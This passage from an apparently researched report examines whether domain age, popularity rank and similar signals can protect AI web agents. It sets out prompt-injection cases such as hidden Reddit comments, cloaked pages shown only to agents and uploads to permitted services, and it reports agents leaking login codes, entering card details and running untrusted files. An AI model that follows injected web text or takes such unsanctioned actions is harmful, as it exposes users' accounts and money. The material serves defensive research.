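The classifier, also called COMAR, uses 38 features and classified 97% of the phishing domains correctly. The most useful features were signs that somebody had put work into the site, such as many internal links and a long homepage. Passive DNS features added almost nothing, and a place on a popularity list was only weak evidence that a site had a legitimate owner.

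Maroofi and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, based on an industry survey, that treats a domain as the attacker's own if it reached a blocklist within three months of registration or has a brand name in it. The rule wrongly classed 27% of the attackers' domains as hacked, because they were older than three months and had inconspicuous names. A new domain can also be a legitimate site that was hacked. In separate data on 18,810 hacked sites, 12% were hacked within three months of registration and about 32% within a year.

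### Five more estimates

SIDN Labs' *Applying the COMAR classifier to 35k unique phishing URLs* covers phishing addresses from the first half of 2021. COMAR classed 24% of the 35,519 domains as hacked.

De Silva, Nabeel and colleagues, in *Compromised or Attacker-Owned* (2021), counted web pages instead of domains. They used more than 800 million VirusTotal scans from August to November 2019 and trained models to separate "public" domains, where many customers can publish, from private ones. Public domains made up less than 1% of the domains with malicious sites but hosted 46.5% of the malicious pages. On private domains, 65.6% of the malicious sites were on hacked domains. The total share on domains that attackers didn't own was therefore

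46.5% + (53.5% × 65.6%) ≈ 82%.

In *Characterizing and Mitigating Phishing Attacks at ccTLD Scale*, Moura, Daniels and colleagues (2024) matched registration records from the Dutch, Belgian and Irish registries with a commercial blocklist and identified 28,754 phishing domains. The data covered up to ten years for .nl and about four for .be and .ie. They concluded, mainly from the domains' age, that 80% had been hacked.

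In the most recent large count, however, attackers had registered most of the phishing domains themselves. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026), which publishes data from the consulting firm Interisle, reports that they had registered 74% of 3.1 million phishing domains from May 2025 to April 2026. The center reports a share of 81% for the following quarter.

| Source | What it counts | Attackers' own domains | Other people's domains |
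|---|---|---|---|
| Maroofi and colleagues | Phishing domains, 2019 | 58% | 42% |
| Maroofi and colleagues | Malware domains, 2019 | 43% | 57% |
| De Silva and colleagues | Malicious pages, 2019 | 18% | 82% |
| SIDN Labs | Phishing domains, 2021 | 76% | 24% |
| Moura and colleagues | Phishing domains under .nl, .be and .ie, 2013–2023 | 20% | 80% |
| Cybercrime Information Center | Phishing domains, 2025–2026 | 74% | 26% |
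| Mashood and Nabeel | Flagged domains of all kinds, 2026 | 89% | 11% |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Most of these studies count a platform with 50,000 phishing pages as one domain, and Maroofi and colleagues left out free hosting. De Silva and colleagues' page count is probably closer to what a web agent encounters, since an agent opens individual pages, but their data is seven years old.

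The definitions of a hacked domain also vary. Interisle counts every phishing domain as hacked unless it has evidence that an attacker registered it (Strutt and Piscitello, *Phishing Landscape 2026*, 2026). Moura and colleagues used a seven-day age cut-off for maliciously registered domains, so their hacked group may include domains that attackers had registered and aged. Any such error hardly matters for an age rule, because an old domain passes regardless of who owns it. Mashood and Nabeel's 11% is probably too low for established sites, because they included only domains that first appeared on VirusTotal in 2026.

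National registries see a different mix partly because of whom the phishers imitate. Someone imitating a Dutch bank benefits from a convincing Dutch domain name, while someone who wants Microsoft passwords from people anywhere can use whatever site is easy to hack and avoid the registration fee. The .nl domains used to imitate Dutch companies had a median age of 2.5 days, compared with almost five years for those used to imitate American companies. International companies were the more common target in all three countries.

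Strict registration rules also raise the share of abuse that comes from hacked sites, because they reduce malicious registrations but don't stop anyone from hacking an existing site. The Irish registry accepts only people and businesses with a connection to Ireland, and staff check each application. Moura and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated phishing on newly registered domains, although someone once got 120 domains with forged documents. The Belgian registry holds back about 30% of new registrations until the buyer proves their identity.

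SIDN Labs found that attackers had themselves registered almost 96% of the phishing domains under newer generic endings, such as .top and .xyz. The lab suggests that many domains under these endings have no website to hack, but says that this needs more research.

The type of abuse probably matters because phishing depends on what people see in the address bar. A name like "paypal-support" helps a phisher, but a program that downloads malware in the background works the same under any name. That may be why Maroofi and colleagues found more hacked sites among the malware domains than among the phishing domains.

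### What age and rank rules let through

The SIDN Labs figures allow a rough estimate for a rule that refuses domains less than a year old. About 16% of the attackers' own domains were at least a year old when they reached a blocklist, and about 57% of the hacked domains were at least six years old. The rule would have let through at least

(76% × 16%) + (24% × 57%) ≈ 26%

of the phishing domains. In Moura and colleagues' data it would have let through more than half, since the median age was about four and a half years under .nl and higher under .be and .ie. So an age rule can refuse most phishing domains in worldwide data and still fail against most of those under a national ending.

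A popularity rule looks much better by this kind of count. Only 4,422 of Mashood and Nabeel's 1.52 million domains, or 0.3%, were in Tranco's top 500,000, so most hacked sites are evidently small. But the study leaves out sites that VirusTotal had seen before 2026, which probably include most popular ones. It also counts each platform at most once. A popularity rule is a reasonable defence against hacked small sites, though it also blocks honest small sites, and it is a poor defence against malicious pages on large platforms.

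Checking whether a page's exact address is in a web index may catch some malicious pages on hacked sites that domain age and popularity rank miss. Maroofi and colleagues found that the homepage of a hacked site usually has no link to the phishing page, because attackers avoid changing the homepage. A crawler that only follows links from the homepage wouldn't find the phishing page, so it wouldn't be in the index. But an attacker can help a crawler find it by linking to it from another site, and the index doesn't help if the attacker adds hostile text to a page that is already indexed.

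A gate can assess a hacked site more precisely by checking the page and its recent changes as well as the domain. Its decision should also expire after a time. De Silva and colleagues recommend blocking attackers' own domains permanently but hacked ones only temporarily, since the owner may clean up the site.

### Free hosting and user pages

Anyone can open an account on a free hosting platform and get an address such as name.pages.dev. The registrable domain, pages.dev, belongs to the platform, so the new page immediately has the platform's age, rank and DNS record. Strutt and Piscitello note that businesses trust domains such as pages.dev and windows.net, and so implicitly trust every customer's address under them. Developer platforms also struggle to find disguised scripts quickly. Some now offer AI tools that can produce a near-copy of a brand's page with a working login form.

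The Cybercrime Information Center counted 432,990 phishing attacks on such platforms in the year to April 2026, about 10% of all attacks. That was more than twice its count of 202,585 for the year before. The exact level is uncertain, because Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) had earlier given 256,026 for that previous year.

The share of phishing attacks hosted on platforms can change quickly. It fell from 24% in the year to April 2024 to 13% in the following year, according to Interisle's 2025 figures. Strutt and Piscitello attribute the fall largely to a decrease on Google's Blogspot. A platform's trust score therefore depends on how well its abuse team is doing this year, which its domain's age doesn't show.

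Scoring each customer's address separately would be a clear improvement. The Public Suffix List, a public file that browsers also use, records many domains under which different people control different names. Maroofi and colleagues used it to remove free hosting from their data, and a gate could use it to treat name.pages.dev as a new, unranked site instead of as part of pages.dev. The registry has no creation date for such a name, but passive DNS can show when somebody first looked it up.

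The list is incomplete, and Maroofi and colleagues still found hosting services by hand after applying it. Some platforms also put the customer's name in the URL path, which DNS records don't show. For these platforms, a gate must score the part of the path that identifies the customer, which requires rules for how each platform divides its addresses.

Separate scores also fail if the attacker takes over an established customer's account. Cisco's threat research group, Talos (2026), describes a phishing campaign that used SharePoint and Microsoft 365 to get past many email filters. An organisation's SharePoint address may be ten years old and used every day, so only checking the document or looking for unusual account activity would reveal the attack.

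### Forgotten subdomains

Large organisations often point a subdomain at a cloud service, for example to run a test or an event. They do this with a CNAME record, a DNS entry that makes one name an alias for another. If the organisation later closes the service but leaves the record in place, someone else may be able to claim the abandoned name at the cloud provider. Visitors to the subdomain then reach that person's pages.

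*Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor* (Portal and Burton, 2025) describes a group that Infoblox calls Hazy Hawk, which has hijacked forgotten DNS records since at least December 2023. In February 2025 it took over a subdomain of cdc.gov, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's domain. Hundreds of new pages appeared there and ranked high in search results because of the CDC's reputation. Other victims included the University of California, Berkeley, the Australian health department and Deloitte. The pages advertised videos or sports broadcasts and led people to scams and malware.

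These pages passed every domain-level check. They could also pass a check against an address index, since search engines had crawled them. Many were partial copies of legitimate websites, which would make them look harmless to a crawler. The group also showed different pages to different visitors. Someone who followed a CDC link through a VPN saw only a message about an anonymous proxy, while someone on a home connection reached the scams, so a scanner in a data centre might have missed the scams.

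Scoring the full host name is better than scoring cdc.gov, but the host name's age may not help, because a forgotten subdomain can be years old and have a genuine DNS record from its earlier use. A sudden change is more informative. If a host name has been quiet for a year and then gains hundreds of pages about football, a gate has good reason to refuse it or ask the user. Palo Alto Networks searches for dormant domains that become busy, and the same method could work for host names.

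A gate can also follow the alias and check where it leads. In an earlier case that Portal and Burton describe, a subdomain of msn.com pointed to a separate domain whose registration had lapsed, and a spammer registered it for a few dollars. Checking the age of that second domain would have exposed the takeover. This check doesn't work for the CDC's subdomain, because its alias led to Microsoft's cloud service, which is also old and popular.

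Abandoned cloud names are hard to find, so Portal and Burton think Hazy Hawk must have access to a commercial passive DNS service. Some providers, including Microsoft, have added protections. Other errors in DNS settings are easier to exploit. Infoblox finds thousands of domains a day that may be vulnerable to a method called Sitting Ducks, which works when a domain's records name a server that no longer answers for it. Attackers have hijacked tens of thousands of domains since 2020. The best remedy in both cases is for the owner to delete or correct the old record, which the operator of a gate can't do.

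### Redirects

An open redirect is a page on a legitimate site that forwards visitors to any address included in the link. The link begins with the trusted site's name, so a gate that checks only the first address allows it. In January 2025, Hazy Hawk used an open redirect on the University of Bristol's website to send people to a Michelin subdomain it had taken over. The group also used several link shorteners, a type of service that includes Bitly and TinyURL and forwards visitors by design rather than because of a mistake by the site's owner.

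The gate should check every address in the chain before the browser connects to it. Many of the CDC links went first to a Blogspot page and then to viralclipnow.xyz, a domain that had none of the CDC's reputation. The Blogspot subdomain had appeared in passive DNS only a month earlier. A gate that scored each customer's subdomain separately and checked each step would have had two more chances to stop the agent. In the Bristol case, however, the next step was Michelin's domain, which would have passed on age and rank.

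Checking the destination in advance is less reliable, because Hazy Hawk sends visitors through traffic distribution systems, which choose a destination based on the visitor's device and location. The first visit may end at a scam and the second at an Amazon page. The gate therefore has to check the redirects the agent itself follows, whether the server sends them or a script on the page triggers them.

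Checking before connecting also helps prevent leaks, because a redirect link can contain private data. An exact-address index would usually refuse such a link at the start.

### Services that accept data from anyone

Attackers can also use a permitted service to receive stolen data. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed that a malicious document could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload used Claude's tool for running code, which by default could connect only to a short list of approved domains, mostly sources of software packages. The list also included Anthropic's own API, where any customer can store files.

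The service accepted up to 30 megabytes (about 240 million bits) at a time, compared with about 143 bits in Ayush Paul's whole attack on Claude's fetch tool. Anthropic first closed Rehberger's report as out of scope. Five days later, it confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed a process error.

*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that in January 2026 PromptArmor found the same weakness in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product with a default list of permitted domains. The attacker could again collect the user's files from an account on the permitted service.

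Age, rank and DNS history can't detect this, because the agent is connecting to the genuine service. An address index doesn't help either, because every customer uploads to the same address and the private data travels in the body of the request.

Rehberger proposes letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The same principle applies to file storage, shared documents, online forms and code repositories. For each service on an allowlist, the gate's operator should ask whether a stranger with an account there could read what the agent sends. If so, the gate needs to limit the account or block uploads, as CELLMATE can by permitting only named actions.

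### Routes against signals

In the table below, "passes" means the signal gives a gate no reason to refuse. The first three signals describe the registrable domain that the agent contacts first. The table also includes hostile comments and expired domains with a new owner, which get past the same signals.

| Route | Domain age | Popularity rank | DNS record | Exact-address index | Finer measure |
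|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New page on a hacked site | Usually passes | Usually fails, since most hacked sites are small | Passes until someone reports it | Passes once crawled | Judge the page, and look for links to it from the rest of the site |
| Hostile text added to an existing page on a hacked site | Usually passes | Usually fails | Passes until someone reports it | Passes | Check what has changed on the page |
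| Free account on a large platform | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes once crawled | Score each customer's name or path separately |
| Forgotten subdomain | Passes | Passes if the organisation is well known | Passes | Passes once crawled | Follow the alias, and look for sudden activity on the host name |
| Open redirect or link shortener | Passes | Usually passes | Passes | Fails if the link is new | Check every address in the chain before connecting |
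| Upload to a permitted service | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, since the data isn't in the address | Allow only the user's own account, or block uploads |
| Expired domain with a new owner | Passes if sold before deletion | Sometimes passes | Often passes | Passes for old addresses | Look for a change of owner |
| Hostile comment on a popular site | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Separate users' posts from the site's own content |

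## What changes when the target is an AI agent

The abuse studies described so far mostly count pages that deceive people or infect their computers. A page can misdirect an agent with a few sentences that human visitors never notice, so these studies may be a poor guide to which sites are dangerous for agents.

### Instructions to AI systems on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts for prompt injections. The pages came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, then reviewed the matches using automatic grouping and manual checks. They found more examples through Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for servers.

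In total, the researchers confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Only the Common Crawl data can show how common injections are, because they used the other two services specifically to look for them. Common Crawl contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. More than half of the initial matches in Common Crawl were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

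The site's own operator had placed most of the injections in Common Crawl:

| Who supplied the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| A contributor, for example in a job advertisement | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, for example in a comment | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Many of these operators apparently wanted to keep AI systems away. Across all three sources, 4,093 injections were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular phrase. A larger group of 8,894 was meant to disrupt the AI system, often by telling it to return random numbers. The groups overlap, and some of the disruptive messages also forbid AI companies from training on the site. Only 13 injections, on 10 hosts, were meant to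 extract secrets.

This makes the data a weak sample of attackers. A blogger who tells AI crawlers to output nonsense has no reason to buy an aged domain or fake a popularity rank. Contributors and users are more like the attackers who exploit a site's reputation. They account for less than a fifth of the injections but 106 of the 285 hosts (37%).

The search for typical injection phrases probably also misses subtler attacks. Shapira and colleagues got their high success rates with text that looked like helpful guidance for the user's task and didn't tell the agent to ignore anything. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, where an attacker can post without owning a site.

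### Popular sites and old pages

Khodayari and colleagues compared the affected domains with Tranco's February 2026 list. Injections were less common in the top 10,000, whatever the site's subject, and much more common beyond rank 100,000. A gate that admitted only the top 10,000 would probably have avoided most of the affected sites. But it would mainly have protected agents from small site owners who dislike scraping, rather than from thieves.

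Sites for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services were exceptions, with elevated rates even in some of the higher rank brackets. These exceptions may be more relevant to AI agents because job and shopping sites often publish text from outsiders, and a job applicant or seller can profit from influencing the AI systems that read it.

The study also allows a test of prior existence. For each page from Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues looked for copies in the Internet Archive from 3, 6 and 12 months earlier, and checked whether those copies already contained an injection. A year earlier, 89.0% of the pages were in the archive, and 65.8% of those already had an injection. The share of all the pages that were both archived and already affected was therefore

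0.890 × 0.658 ≈ 0.586.

The same calculation for the other dates divides the 9,681 pages in the comparison as follows:

| Time before October 2025 | Archived with an injection | Archived without one | No archived copy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88.8% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| 6 months | 71.0% | 20.9% | 8.1% |
| 12 months | 58.6% | 30.5% | 11.0% |

A gate that required a copy of the page from a year earlier would have let through 89% of the pages with injections. About 59% had contained the injection for at least a year, and another 30% had built up their history before anyone added it.

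A rule that only required a page to be in a crawler's index would have done even worse. Every page in the sample came from Common Crawl, so a rule that used Common Crawl's index would have admitted all of them.

These percentages aren't reliable estimates of the rates for real attacks. The pages come from only 285 hosts, so a few operators with large sites strongly influence the result. An operator who puts a standing notice to AI crawlers on every page will probably leave it there for years, while a thief might remove the text after a week. Khodayari and colleagues also didn't check how many ordinary pages had a copy from a year earlier. If that share is also about 89%, the rule doesn't separate affected pages from harmless ones.

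Checking the text would have worked much better on this sample. The researchers found every page in it by searching for certain phrases, so a gate that searched for the same phrases could have flagged them all, regardless of age. It would also flag tutorials about prompt injection, and an attacker who knew the phrases could avoid them.

### How often models obeyed

To see whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 of them at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They gave each model every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

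Small models that received the page as plain text followed the most injections, at 8%. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows a passage was invisible to human readers, so the injection looks like part of the article. The rate was 1.1% when models received the page's HTML code, but it was this low partly because 20.3% of those runs ended in an error, usually when the page was too long for the model. The two closed-source models followed 0.6% of the injections and explicitly identified about a quarter. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

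These rates are much lower than the 80% to 100% that Shapira and colleagues reported, but that study tested agents that could act, using attacks written to suit the task. The injections in the 2026 study were mostly crude, and its models could only write summaries.

### Attacks in the field

For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched Common Crawl and found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions meant to improve AI summaries, and attempts to drive AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finished loading. The few injections that aimed to steal data or delete files looked like experiments, and Google saw little sign of attackers using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Even so, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

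Security companies have seen more purposeful attacks. Zscaler documented two campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. Forcepoint found ten more injections, some aimed at financial fraud or at stealing the keys that programs use to access online services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.

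In *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), Unit 42 reports the first injection it had seen that was meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. If such an injection works, the attacker's advertisement can run on sites with long, clean records. Shapira and colleagues note that advertisers can also choose their audience, such as the customers of a particular bank.

### Agents misled through reputable sites

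In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a well-known platform could lead an agent to a hostile site. They made up a refrigerator, registered a domain for it, got the site into Google's index and wrote about the product on Reddit. The site asked visitors to enter credit card details to see the technical specifications.

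Anthropic's Computer Use agent entered the card details in all 10 trials when it started from a Reddit post that linked to the site, but in none of 10 when the researchers gave it the site's address directly. In two similar tests that began on Reddit, the agent downloaded and ran an untrusted file in all 10 trials of one, and sent a fraudulent email to one of the user's contacts in all 10 trials of the other. The simplest posts were the most effective.

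Li and colleagues conclude that the agent trusted the hostile site because a reputable platform had led to it. The difference between 10 out of 10 and none is too large to be chance, but it may have another cause. The Reddit post also told the agent to complete the user's request on the other site, and the agent didn't see that instruction when it received the address directly. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to put the same post on an unknown forum.

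A gate could have stopped this attack at the second step, because the refrigerator's domain was new and unpopular. Li and colleagues recommend lists of trusted domains, checks on redirects, and user confirmation before an agent opens a new domain. Checking whether the address was in a search index would not have helped, because the researchers had made sure Google indexed the site.

An attack that stays on well-known sites is harder to stop. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser maker Brave, demonstrated one against Perplexity's Comet in *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025). A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit post, and a comment hidden behind a spoiler tag contained instructions for the agent. Comet looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in Gmail and posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. An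 attacker could then have taken over the Perplexity account.

Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail would all pass a test of age, rank or DNS history. The attacker got the data through a public reply and so didn't need a server. A check on exact addresses might have interrupted the attack at the step where the agent had to open Perplexity's site under an unusual form of its address. Limiting what the agent could do while summarising would have been a more dependable defence.

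Perplexity's first fix, two days after the report, was incomplete. A later test suggested that the company had solved the problem, but after publication Chaikin and Sahib found that the fix was still incomplete. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that further disclosures showed the problem affected more than one browser, and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

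In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) misled two open-source agents through a page on Pastebin, a long-established site where anyone can publish text. After the researchers marked web content as data and added safety rules to the prompt, the agents rejected most simple attacks of this kind.

Other tests support the use of reputation signals. In *Scamlexity* (2025), the security company Guardio describes a fake Walmart shop it built with a single instruction to an AI tool. When the testers told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there, it sometimes refused and sometimes asked the user to finish the purchase. In other runs it entered the saved address and card details and completed the order. Guardio doesn't report how often each outcome occurred.

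In a second test, Guardio sent a fake bank email that linked to a real phishing page. The page had been online for several days, but Google Safe Browsing didn't yet flag it. Comet opened the link and helped the user fill in the fake login form. A gate that rejected new or unranked domains would probably have blocked the shop, and perhaps the phishing page if its domain was also new.

### Pages that only agents see

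Cloaking weakens one argument for trusting old or popular sites, which is that earlier visitors would have noticed any abuse. A site's owner can show hostile text to agents and a harmless page to everyone else.

Suppose that each visitor who receives the hostile version has a probability *r* of reporting it. The chance that nobody has reported it after *n* such visits is

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

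Suppose, with invented figures, that each visitor who sees the hostile version has a one in a thousand chance (*r*) of reporting it, and that the site has 10,000 visitors. If all of them see the hostile version, the chance that nobody reports it is about 0.005%. If only agents see it, and they make up 1% of visitors, that chance rises to about 90%. It would probably be higher in practice, because an agent's user often sees only the answer, not the page.

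*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) explains why agents are easy to identify. Some announce themselves by name or connect from published internet addresses. Others use browser automation software that a page can detect, or fill in forms faster than a person could. Many people use the same few products, so their agents look alike, whereas ordinary browsers differ in fonts, screen sizes and settings.

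Zychlinski tested the idea on an internal website with Cursor, a programming tool, running models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The site showed people ordinary software documentation, but showed agents a page that required a secret key stored on the user's computer to view the documentation. The attack worked with all three models, though Zychlinski doesn't report how many times each was tested.

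Cloaking also makes a crawler's earlier copy of a page unreliable. An address index shows that a page existed, and a gate could also scan the crawler's copy for hostile text. But if the site recognises the crawler, that copy will be harmless. Crawling more often doesn't help, because the site can send different pages to the crawler and the agent at the same time. Tenable and Ayush Paul both used cloaking to show hostile text only to the AI systems they were testing.

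An agent that reads the crawler's stored copy avoids the mismatch, since the page can't change between the check and the visit. This helps only if the crawler received the harmless version. An AI company's crawler may also identify itself, so an attacker can serve it the hostile version, which the company then stores and passes to its agents.

### How common such cloaking is

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, checked the 10,000 most popular sites in Tranco's list of 18 October 2026 for cloaking aimed at AI agents. They fetched each page with what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser, then repeated the request under 15 other names, such as ChatGPT-User. They got usable results from 4,705 distinct sites.

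When the researchers used the name ChatGPT-User, 74% of the sites sent the same page they sent to Chrome, 5% sent a different one and 21% refused. Most of the differences had nothing to do with AI, since an unknown bot also received a different page on 2.9% of sites. The researchers confirmed only four sites that addressed AI systems in text that they did not send to Chrome. Three of these were harmless and involved technical documentation.

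The fourth, a major news publisher, gave AI systems pages containing a bank's sponsored text, while people and Google's search crawler received the pages without it. The publisher presumably had a commercial arrangement and did not intend to steal anything. But neither its rank nor a check based on Google's copy would have revealed the difference.

Some popular sites also try to influence AI systems openly. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a web page to Chrome, 17% published an llms.txt file, which gives AI systems information about a site. About 70 sites used the file to tell models how to describe them, which sources to prefer or which products to recommend. In tests of 66 such instructions, models' answers followed an instruction about seven percentage points more often when it was included. Warning the models not to trust retrieved text barely changed the effect. Concern for reputation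 may deter a site's owner from theft, but the owner still has a reason to bias an agent's advice.

Chen and colleagues found few cloaked sites in the top 10,000, which is reassuring about those sites, but malicious cloaking is least likely there. Their results don't rule out cloaking aimed at AI companies' verified systems, because they could not send requests from the companies' IP addresses. They checked only 326 URLs through Anthropic's own fetching service.

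### Fetching the page twice

Chen and colleagues suggest that AI search services also fetch pages as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. A simple comparison causes many false alarms, because pages change all the time. Even two visits from the same Chrome browser appeared to differ on 7.2% of sites. To correct for this, the researchers fetched each page several times as Chrome and calculated

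Δ = min(*d*₁, *d*₂) − *v*.

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences between the agent's copy and each of two browser copies, and *v* is the difference between those two browser copies. Each difference is one minus the Jaccard index of the copies' five-word sequences. A short injection may hardly change Δ on a long page, so a second measure counts words in sentences that appear only in the agent's copy.

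Together, the two measures found 97% of the changes the researchers planted in test pages, and wrongly flagged 0.9% of real sites. A gate could use the method for unfamiliar sites, though this would require extra requests. The browser copies must come from an internet address that nobody associates with the agent's maker, or the site can cloak those too. The comparison also doesn't work well on pages that require a login, and it can't detect a hostile comment that the site sends to every visitor.

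Agents could instead disguise themselves as people, as Zychlinski suggests. They already have a reason to do so, because many sites refuse them. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, 61% of the refusals that software met under AI names disappeared when it called itself Chrome. Chen and colleagues prefer signed requests that prove an agent's identity, since Anthropic's genuine fetching service received 77% of the pages that had refused their imitation of it. Signing conflicts with disguise, because a signature that gets an honest agent admitted also identifies it to a hostile site.

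### What an attacker can earn

A scammer who targets people needs a story that works on many different individuals. Guardio argues that a scammer who targets agents has to break only one model and can then reuse the method on everyone who relies on that model. The scammer can also buy access to the same agent and practise in private before spending anything on an aged domain.

This reuse has limits. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) took attacks developed against GPT-5.1 and tested them on other models. Attacks hidden in the material the agents handled succeeded 60.0% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 40.4% on GPT-5.2 and 35.9% on GPT-5.4, but only 4.0% and 5.5% of the time on two Claude models. An attack that works on one company's agents may therefore fail on most of another's.

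The success rate determines how much an attacker can afford to spend on reputation. If a domain costs *C* to prepare, an attack succeeds on a share *s* of visits and each success earns *V*, the attacker breaks even after

*C* / (*sV*) visits.

If the domain costs $200 and each successful attack earns $10, the attacker needs 34 visits to break even at a success rate of 60%. The attacker needs 500 visits at 4%, and 25,000 at the 0.08% that Anthropic gives as an upper limit for Claude in Chrome. These rates come from different tests, so the comparison is only an illustration.

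If domain age is the only obstacle, requiring an older domain hurts the attacker far less than making the agent more resistant. Keeping the domain for another year costs about $15, so at a 4% success rate the attacker needs 538 visits to break even instead of 500.

The formula treats each visit as an independent chance, but identical agents tend to all resist an attack or all fall for it. An attack that worked in the attacker's tests may work on almost every agent with the same model and settings until the maker changes something. That change can end the attack everywhere within hours. This favours attackers who prepare many domains in advance and use them quickly, and who can easily let the domains age before using them.

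AI also makes it easier to fill those domains with believable content. Netcraft, a security company, identified 100,000 AI-generated websites that impersonated almost 200 brands, according to the University of Virginia's *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers*. An attacker who wants a domain to look established no longer has to write a year of recipes or product reviews. AI can't change the registration date or create old records in somebody else's archive. A gate that checks those sources can therefore still detect a site that falsely claims to be old, but not one that the attacker registered a year ago and has updated automatically ever since.

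Google expects more attacks for similar reasons. Injections used to be hard to carry out, and the AI systems they misled often couldn't perform harmful actions reliably. Agents are now more valuable targets because they can do more, and attackers can use their own agents to reduce the work.

### Where agents have an advantage

Few people look up a shop's registration date, DNS history and archived homepage before they buy earbuds, but software can do this in seconds for every new site. It can also combine signals that are weak individually, so an attacker has to make them all consistent with one another, which is harder than passing a single test.

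Agents use this advantage only if somebody builds the checks. In Guardio's test, the fake Walmart shop had many signs that it wasn't genuine, but checking for them wasn't part of the task and Comet ignored them. The user couldn't notice them either, because the agent did the shopping. In the email test, Comet kept the user from seeing the sender's suspicious address and made the phishing page look more trustworthy by opening it.

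Letting ordinary software collect the evidence is safer than asking the model whether a page looks honest, because hostile text on the page can influence the model's answer. The model can still help with questions that need judgement, such as whether an archived site and the current one are likely to have the same owner.

People who see frequent warnings get used to clicking through them, but an agent's maker can also program it to stop at them. Chaikin and Sahib say that an agent should never automatically click past a warning about a site's encrypted connection. A gate could apply the same rule to warnings about suspicious domains. But if it refers each warning to the user, the decision goes back to someone who is used to clicking through.

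## What a strict gate costs in blocked legitimate sites

If 1.27% of newly registered domains are malicious, as Unit 42 estimated in 2019, a gate that refuses all of them turns away

98.73 / 1.27 ≈ 78

other domains for each malicious one it stops. Most of the 78 are no great loss. Unit 42's wider count, which includes parked and nearly empty sites, covered more than 70% of new domains. That leaves at most about 24 ordinary domains for each malicious one.

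The number of other domains the gate blocks for each bad one depends heavily on how "bad" is defined. It is about three at Infoblox's rate of 22.5%, and about 1,100 at the 0.09% that Unit 42's detector flagged in 2022.

A rule that blocks old domains when they suddenly become busy also blocks harmless sites. Liu and colleagues classed 3.8% of such domains as malicious, while 75.2% fit none of their problem categories, so the rule would block about 20 ordinary domains for each malicious one. For example, it might block a village museum's website the day after the museum appears on television.

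### Counting visits instead of domains

These ratios count every domain once, but blocking a domain affects the user only if the agent tries to open it. If agents try to visit the average malicious new domain *k* times as often as the average other new domain, the gate refuses 78/*k* harmless visits for each harmful one. When *k* is 10, it refuses about eight.

*k* is probably above 1. Few tasks need a week-old domain, so when an agent opens one, there is a fair chance that someone planted the link. Attackers also try to draw visitors to their pages, while most parked domains get very few. But *k* could be lower for an agent that opens new sites mainly because its user names them. None of these studies measured *k*.

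Let *c* be the cost of refusing a harmless visit, *D* the damage from a successful attack and *s* the chance that an attack succeeds. Refusing new domains is worthwhile if

*ksD* > 78*c*.

With *k* = 1 and an invented cost of 50 cents per mistaken refusal, an age rule is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than $65 of damage at a success rate of 60%, $975 at 4%, or about $49,000 at 0.08%. The rule is therefore worth much more for an agent that is easy to mislead. If *k* is 10, each threshold is a tenth as large.

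### How far down the rankings AI systems go

A popularity rule would interfere with many more tasks. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with those of five AI search systems, using 4,706 English queries. Tranco's top million included 89% of the sites in the ordinary results but only 81% to 86% of those the AI systems used. A gate that admitted only the top million would refuse 14% to 19% of the sites the AI systems used.

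For Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, 34% of sources were in the top 1,000 and 85% in the top million. If we assume that the 51 percentage points in between are spread evenly over the three tenfold steps, we can estimate the effect of other cut-offs:

| Sites the gate admits | Share of AI Overview sources refused |
|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 66% |
| Top 10,000 | about 49% |
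| Top 100,000 | about 32% |
| Top million | 15% |

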